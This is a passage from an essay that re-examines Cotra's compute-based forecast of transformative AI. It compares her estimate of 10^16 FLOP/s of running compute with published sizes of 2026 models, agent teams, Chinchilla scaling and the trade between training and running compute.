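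Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no AI could yet do. But even the trend in the study was an improvement of only about 70% a year. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's task was easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier tasks had much more room for improvement.

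By his account, the forecast has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. An error in the running compute estimate would have caused the same ten-year error only if the true figure were about 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousand times lower than Cotra's. A tenfold error in that estimate would have mattered much less than the error in the growth rate.

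However, this doesn't mean the training requirement was right. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moves the model's date from 2040 to around 2030. Alexander attributes this change to the new growth rates, but those alone move the date only to late 2034. The recalculation also lowers the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2×10^32 FLOP, which alone moves the date to 2032. So in this model, the lower requirement matters more than the faster growth.

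The lower requirement is based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so systems that had reached 2.5% must have been closer to full automation than he had assumed. If running compute were the only reason for the lower requirement, the true figure would be around 10^14 FLOP/s, about 100 times lower than Cotra's. But a shorter horizon or a smaller need for data would also lower the requirement, and the 2.5% figure is very uncertain.

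Cotra's model also gave running compute a range of many orders of magnitude but treated the growth rates as single numbers. In a review that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research said this probably made the forecast overconfident.

### Chinchilla and the size of brains

The training formula changed in 2022. Cotra had based her exponent of 0.8 largely on a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. They found that the best amount of data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the exponent about 1. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, using about the same training compute, because it trained on much more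 data.

With an exponent of 1, a tenfold error in running compute becomes a 100-fold error in training compute. If training compute grows 10.7-fold per year, that error equals about 1.9 years of growth, instead of 1.7.

Chinchilla's effect on the forecast depends on whether one holds model size or performance constant. If a transformative model must have 3×10^14 parameters, Chinchilla implies that it needs more data than Cotra thought, so it will take more compute to train and arrive later. Cotra drew this conclusion in 2022. Some readers found it odd that a better way of training models should push the forecast later, since developers could still use the old one. If the model must instead reach a certain level of performance, Chinchilla reduces the compute needed to train it.

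Chinchilla also supports the earlier objection that brain size is a poor guide to model size because evolution balanced size against learning differently than a developer would. Doubling a model's training data costs a developer about as much as doubling its size. To double its data, an animal would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast, so its brain may be larger than it would need to be if data were easier to get. By Cotra's estimate, GPT-3 had already trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. A model with much less running compute than a brain might match its performance by learning from far more data.

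One reply is that evolution counts as part of a brain's training, so brains have had an enormous amount of data and were limited more by their size. That would reverse the argument and suggest models larger than brains. But the genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10^14–10^15 synapses one by one, so most of what an adult brain knows must come from experience.

A stronger objection is that a small model with a lot of training may know as much as a large one but learn more slowly from new examples. That would be a serious weakness if a transformative model has to pick up new skills on the job, as Cotra assumed.

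If a smaller model can match a larger one by training on more data, the 63-fold calculation no longer applies. A model with a tenth of the running compute and ten times as much training data takes the same amount of compute to train. Cotra's estimate of running compute could then be ten times too high without changing the date when developers can afford the training, but each copy of the model would take a tenth as much compute to run.

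## Checking the number against present models

Some AI developers now publish how large their models are, so it is possible to calculate how much computation those models use while running and compare it with Cotra's 10^16. The formula is:

Running compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per subjective second

The 2 is there because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. A simple network uses all of its parameters for every token, but most large open models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Kimi K3*, the data sheet for a 2026 model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 896 experts. Each token passes through 16 of them, plus two that handle every token, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are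 active for each token.

At human reading speed, a subjective second is about 5 tokens, since many words take more than one. For Kimi K3:

2 × (1.04×10^11 parameters) × (5 tokens per second) ≈ 10^12 FLOP per subjective second

That is about a ten-thousandth of Cotra's figure. Moonshot released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. On its product site, Kimi, the company describes the model as K3 with much more training added at the end, so it should use about the same computation per token.

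Smaller models are even further below 10^16. *Kimi K2.6* lists 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. DeepSeek (2026) gives two active parameter counts for V4.1-Flash, which uses fewer parameters to read text than to write it.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per subjective second | Times below 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.0×10^12 | 9,600 |
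| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2×10^11 | 31,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 1.6×10^11 | 63,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 8×10^10 | 125,000 |

The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text and can exceed all the model's other computation when it handles hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even if this multiplied the computation needed to run Kimi K3 by ten, the model would still be three orders of magnitude below 10^16 FLOP/s. Using human typing speed, which Cotra puts at slightly more than one word per second, would lower the figures by a factor of three or four.

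Most of these models therefore use 10^11–10^12 FLOP per subjective second, which Cotra thought was quite unlikely to be enough for a transformative model.

Kimi K3's running compute is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's estimate, but its total parameter count is only about 100 times lower than her central estimate of 3×10^14. She assumed that a model performs about 30 FLOP per parameter each subjective second, a ratio taken from designs that use every parameter, whereas Kimi K3 performs about 0.4.

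### Closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and outside estimates can be far off. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, but Moonshot later gave the figure as 104 billion.

An error of that size would hardly matter. To use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a closed model would need 10^15 active parameters, about 10,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has. At four bits each, those active parameters alone would take up 500 terabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for all of Kimi K3.

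The difference in performance does not suggest such a difference in size. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 trails both models by several percentage points on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where it scores 23.4% against 28.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

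### What models of this size can do

In 2020 Cotra expected that neural networks trained on short tasks, with techniques much like those of the time, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. Her examples included customer service, scheduling, looking up papers and writing routine code. A small model that does these things before a transformative model exists is therefore consistent with her estimate.

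Present models also handle much longer projects. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 assignments and 420 reviews, it analysed experiments and revised the program that controlled the muscles. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds, but by the end could walk for 11.2 seconds. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

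These results suggest that a model needs far less than 10^16 FLOP per subjective second to do skilled work on a computer. But they don't show that 10^12 is enough for all such work, and reading speed may be the wrong basis for the comparison.

### Counting every token spent on a job

A person may think for a minute and then say one sentence. Present models often do the equivalent by writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The brain was running for the whole minute, so a fairer comparison counts all the tokens a model uses and divides by the human time it replaces:

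FLOP per human second replaced = 2 × active parameters × total tokens ÷ seconds of human work

Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 100 tokens per second and does eight hours of human work in one hour. In that hour it writes 360,000 tokens, which takes 7.2×10^16 FLOP. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the model uses 2.5×10^12 FLOP per second of human work. If 100 of these models share the job and all run for the full hour, they use 2.5×10^14 FLOP per second of human work. That is a quarter of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and one-fortieth of Cotra's for a transformative model.

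These numbers are illustrative, but the speed and team size are realistic. Kimi K3 wrote 62 tokens per second at its release, and Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast as the standard one. According to daily.dev, Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. At 100 tokens per second each, 300 copies of K2.6 would perform 1.9×10^15 FLOP/s. If the whole team worked only as fast as one person, it would use about twice the computation that Carlsmith estimates for that person's brain.

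To reach 10^16 FLOP/s, Kimi K3 would have to generate about 48,000 tokens for every second of human work, or 170 million per hour. Replacing one person would then take nearly 500 copies, each running at 100 tokens per second.

Agents also read a lot of text, including files, web pages and each other's messages. Each new input token takes computation, but a model can store its intermediate results for text it has already read and reuse them. DeepSeek notes that charges for this reuse often make up a large share of the cost of agents. An agent's bill may therefore list far more tokens than the model processed.

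Failed attempts also raise the count. Kimi K3 scores 30.8% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. If every attempt had that chance of success, a finished job would take more than three attempts on average, plus the work of checking them. If the model instead fails at the same tasks every time, more attempts won't help, and this calculation doesn't apply to those tasks.

### Which count to compare with 10^16

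Under Cotra's definition, a model that uses more tokens spends more subjective time. At 5 tokens per subjective second, the single agent in the example spends 20 subjective hours on a job that takes a person eight hours, but its running compute is still 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. This is the right number for checking her training forecast because the forecast depends on the model's size, which does not change when the model reasons for longer or works in a team.

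The count per human second is better for comparing a model with a brain, or for judging whether the model is a cheap substitute for a worker. Tom Davidson roughly estimated the cost in his *Takeoff speeds report*. An A100 graphics processor rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s, so a model running at 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $10 an hour. At the same price, 10^16 FLOP/s costs $100 an hour, more than most workers earn. The team of 100 agents costs $2.50 per hour of human work replaced, and the single agent costs 2.5 cents. Real costs are higher because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle.

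### Exchanging training compute for running compute

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model assumes that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train and about 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s to run. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses 10^24 FLOP per year for the hardest tasks, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. It gets this figure by raising Carlsmith's brain estimate by one to two orders of magnitude, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction. Both figures are close to Cotra's but support hers only weakly, because both models build on the same approach.

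Davidson also treated training compute and runtime compute as partly interchangeable. A developer can improve results by training a better model or by using more computation per task with a weaker one, for example by having it reason longer or by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

His own figures show why a developer would want to make this exchange. A working year of 250 eight-hour days is 7.2 million seconds, so running the model for that long at 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s takes about 1.2×10^23 FLOP. The 10^36 FLOP used for training could run the finished model for about 8 trillion working years, roughly a thousand for every person alive. Few developers would need that much work from it. If the exchange rate were one to one, a developer could train with 1,000 times less compute and accept a model that takes 1,000 times as much to run. The reduced training compute would still be enough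 to run that model for about 8 million working years.

If this is right, the compute needed to run a transformative model depends on how much the developer spent on training it, and the first such model might use far more than later ones.

The exchange has limits, though people disagree about where they are. Davidson thought the evidence supported it over at least a few orders of magnitude, and that in theory it might continue almost indefinitely. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of his work described a theoretical model in which the exchange stops after about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer also objected that Davidson had turned the exchange off by default in his model, although the results were very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it. *GATE* allows about two orders of magnitude.

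Going from one agent to 100 in the earlier example uses up two orders of magnitude. Under the reviewer's limit, a model that runs at 10^12 FLOP per subjective second could benefit from more running compute up to about 10^15 FLOP per subjective second. Any further ability would have to come from better training.

### Better algorithms since 2020

Cotra's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s assumes the algorithms of 2020, so the figure should be lower for a model built today. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to the same performance falls by a factor of about three each year, which gives a rough idea of how much lower. Over six years, training compute would fall by a factor of about 700.

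Only part of this saving would apply to running compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of a model's size. If the savings came equally from smaller models and less data, running compute would have fallen by a factor of about 26, the square root of 700. Cotra's figure would then be about 4×10^14 FLOP/s in 2026.

Kimi K3 is about 400 times below that figure at reading speed, but the team of 100 agents nearly reaches it. So much of the original gap of four orders of magnitude could be due to better algorithms rather than a mistake about what was needed in 2020. However, the split between size and data is a guess, and the adjustment to running compute would be smaller if most of the progress came from better training data.

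### Whether remaining abilities need larger models

No model has yet met Cotra's definition of transformative, under which the world economy would grow by 20–30% a year. Her estimate may have been too high, and models of about the present size may become transformative with better training. Alternatively, present models may lack some abilities that only much larger ones will have.

Slow economic growth does little to decide between them. Davidson warned that economic effects may appear long after AI becomes capable of causing them, because of regulation and the time it takes to adopt new technology. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold if the supply of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay the same.

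The improvement in models of a given size is better evidence. K3.1 Pro uses about as much computation per token as K3, but scores 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in its new family, outperforms V4-Pro, its previous flagship. Davidson's reviewer had suggested that artificial networks might match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses, because they have less noise, run faster and learn by a more effective method. If the cortex has about 10^14 synapses, 1% would be 10^12 parameters, the total size of Kimi K2.6.

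But developers are still making their best models larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters, and K3 followed about a year later with more than three times as many. If better training were enough, Moonshot could presumably have kept the old size and saved money. K3 scores only 42% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, and 28.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

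The missing abilities may not depend on model size. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named two limits of current AI that he found especially plausible: learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. He was unsure how much progress developers had made on either. Cotra's case for long horizons relied on the same kind of learning. A larger model may be better at it, but a new training method might bring the same improvement without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

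Kokotajlo and his colleagues no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. They argue that trends in AI performance have become better evidence, and they extrapolate from the length of coding tasks that models can complete. This method doesn't require an estimate of the compute needed to run a model, but it assumes that the trend in coding will continue and carry over to other work.

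Even if the remaining abilities do need larger models, 10^16 could still be too high for a single model. A model with 100 times as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would use 10^14 FLOP per subjective second, a hundredth of Cotra's figure. But Cotra's figure could be about right for a team of models. A team of 100 copies, working as efficiently as the agents in the earlier example, would use about 2.5×10^16 FLOP per human second replaced.
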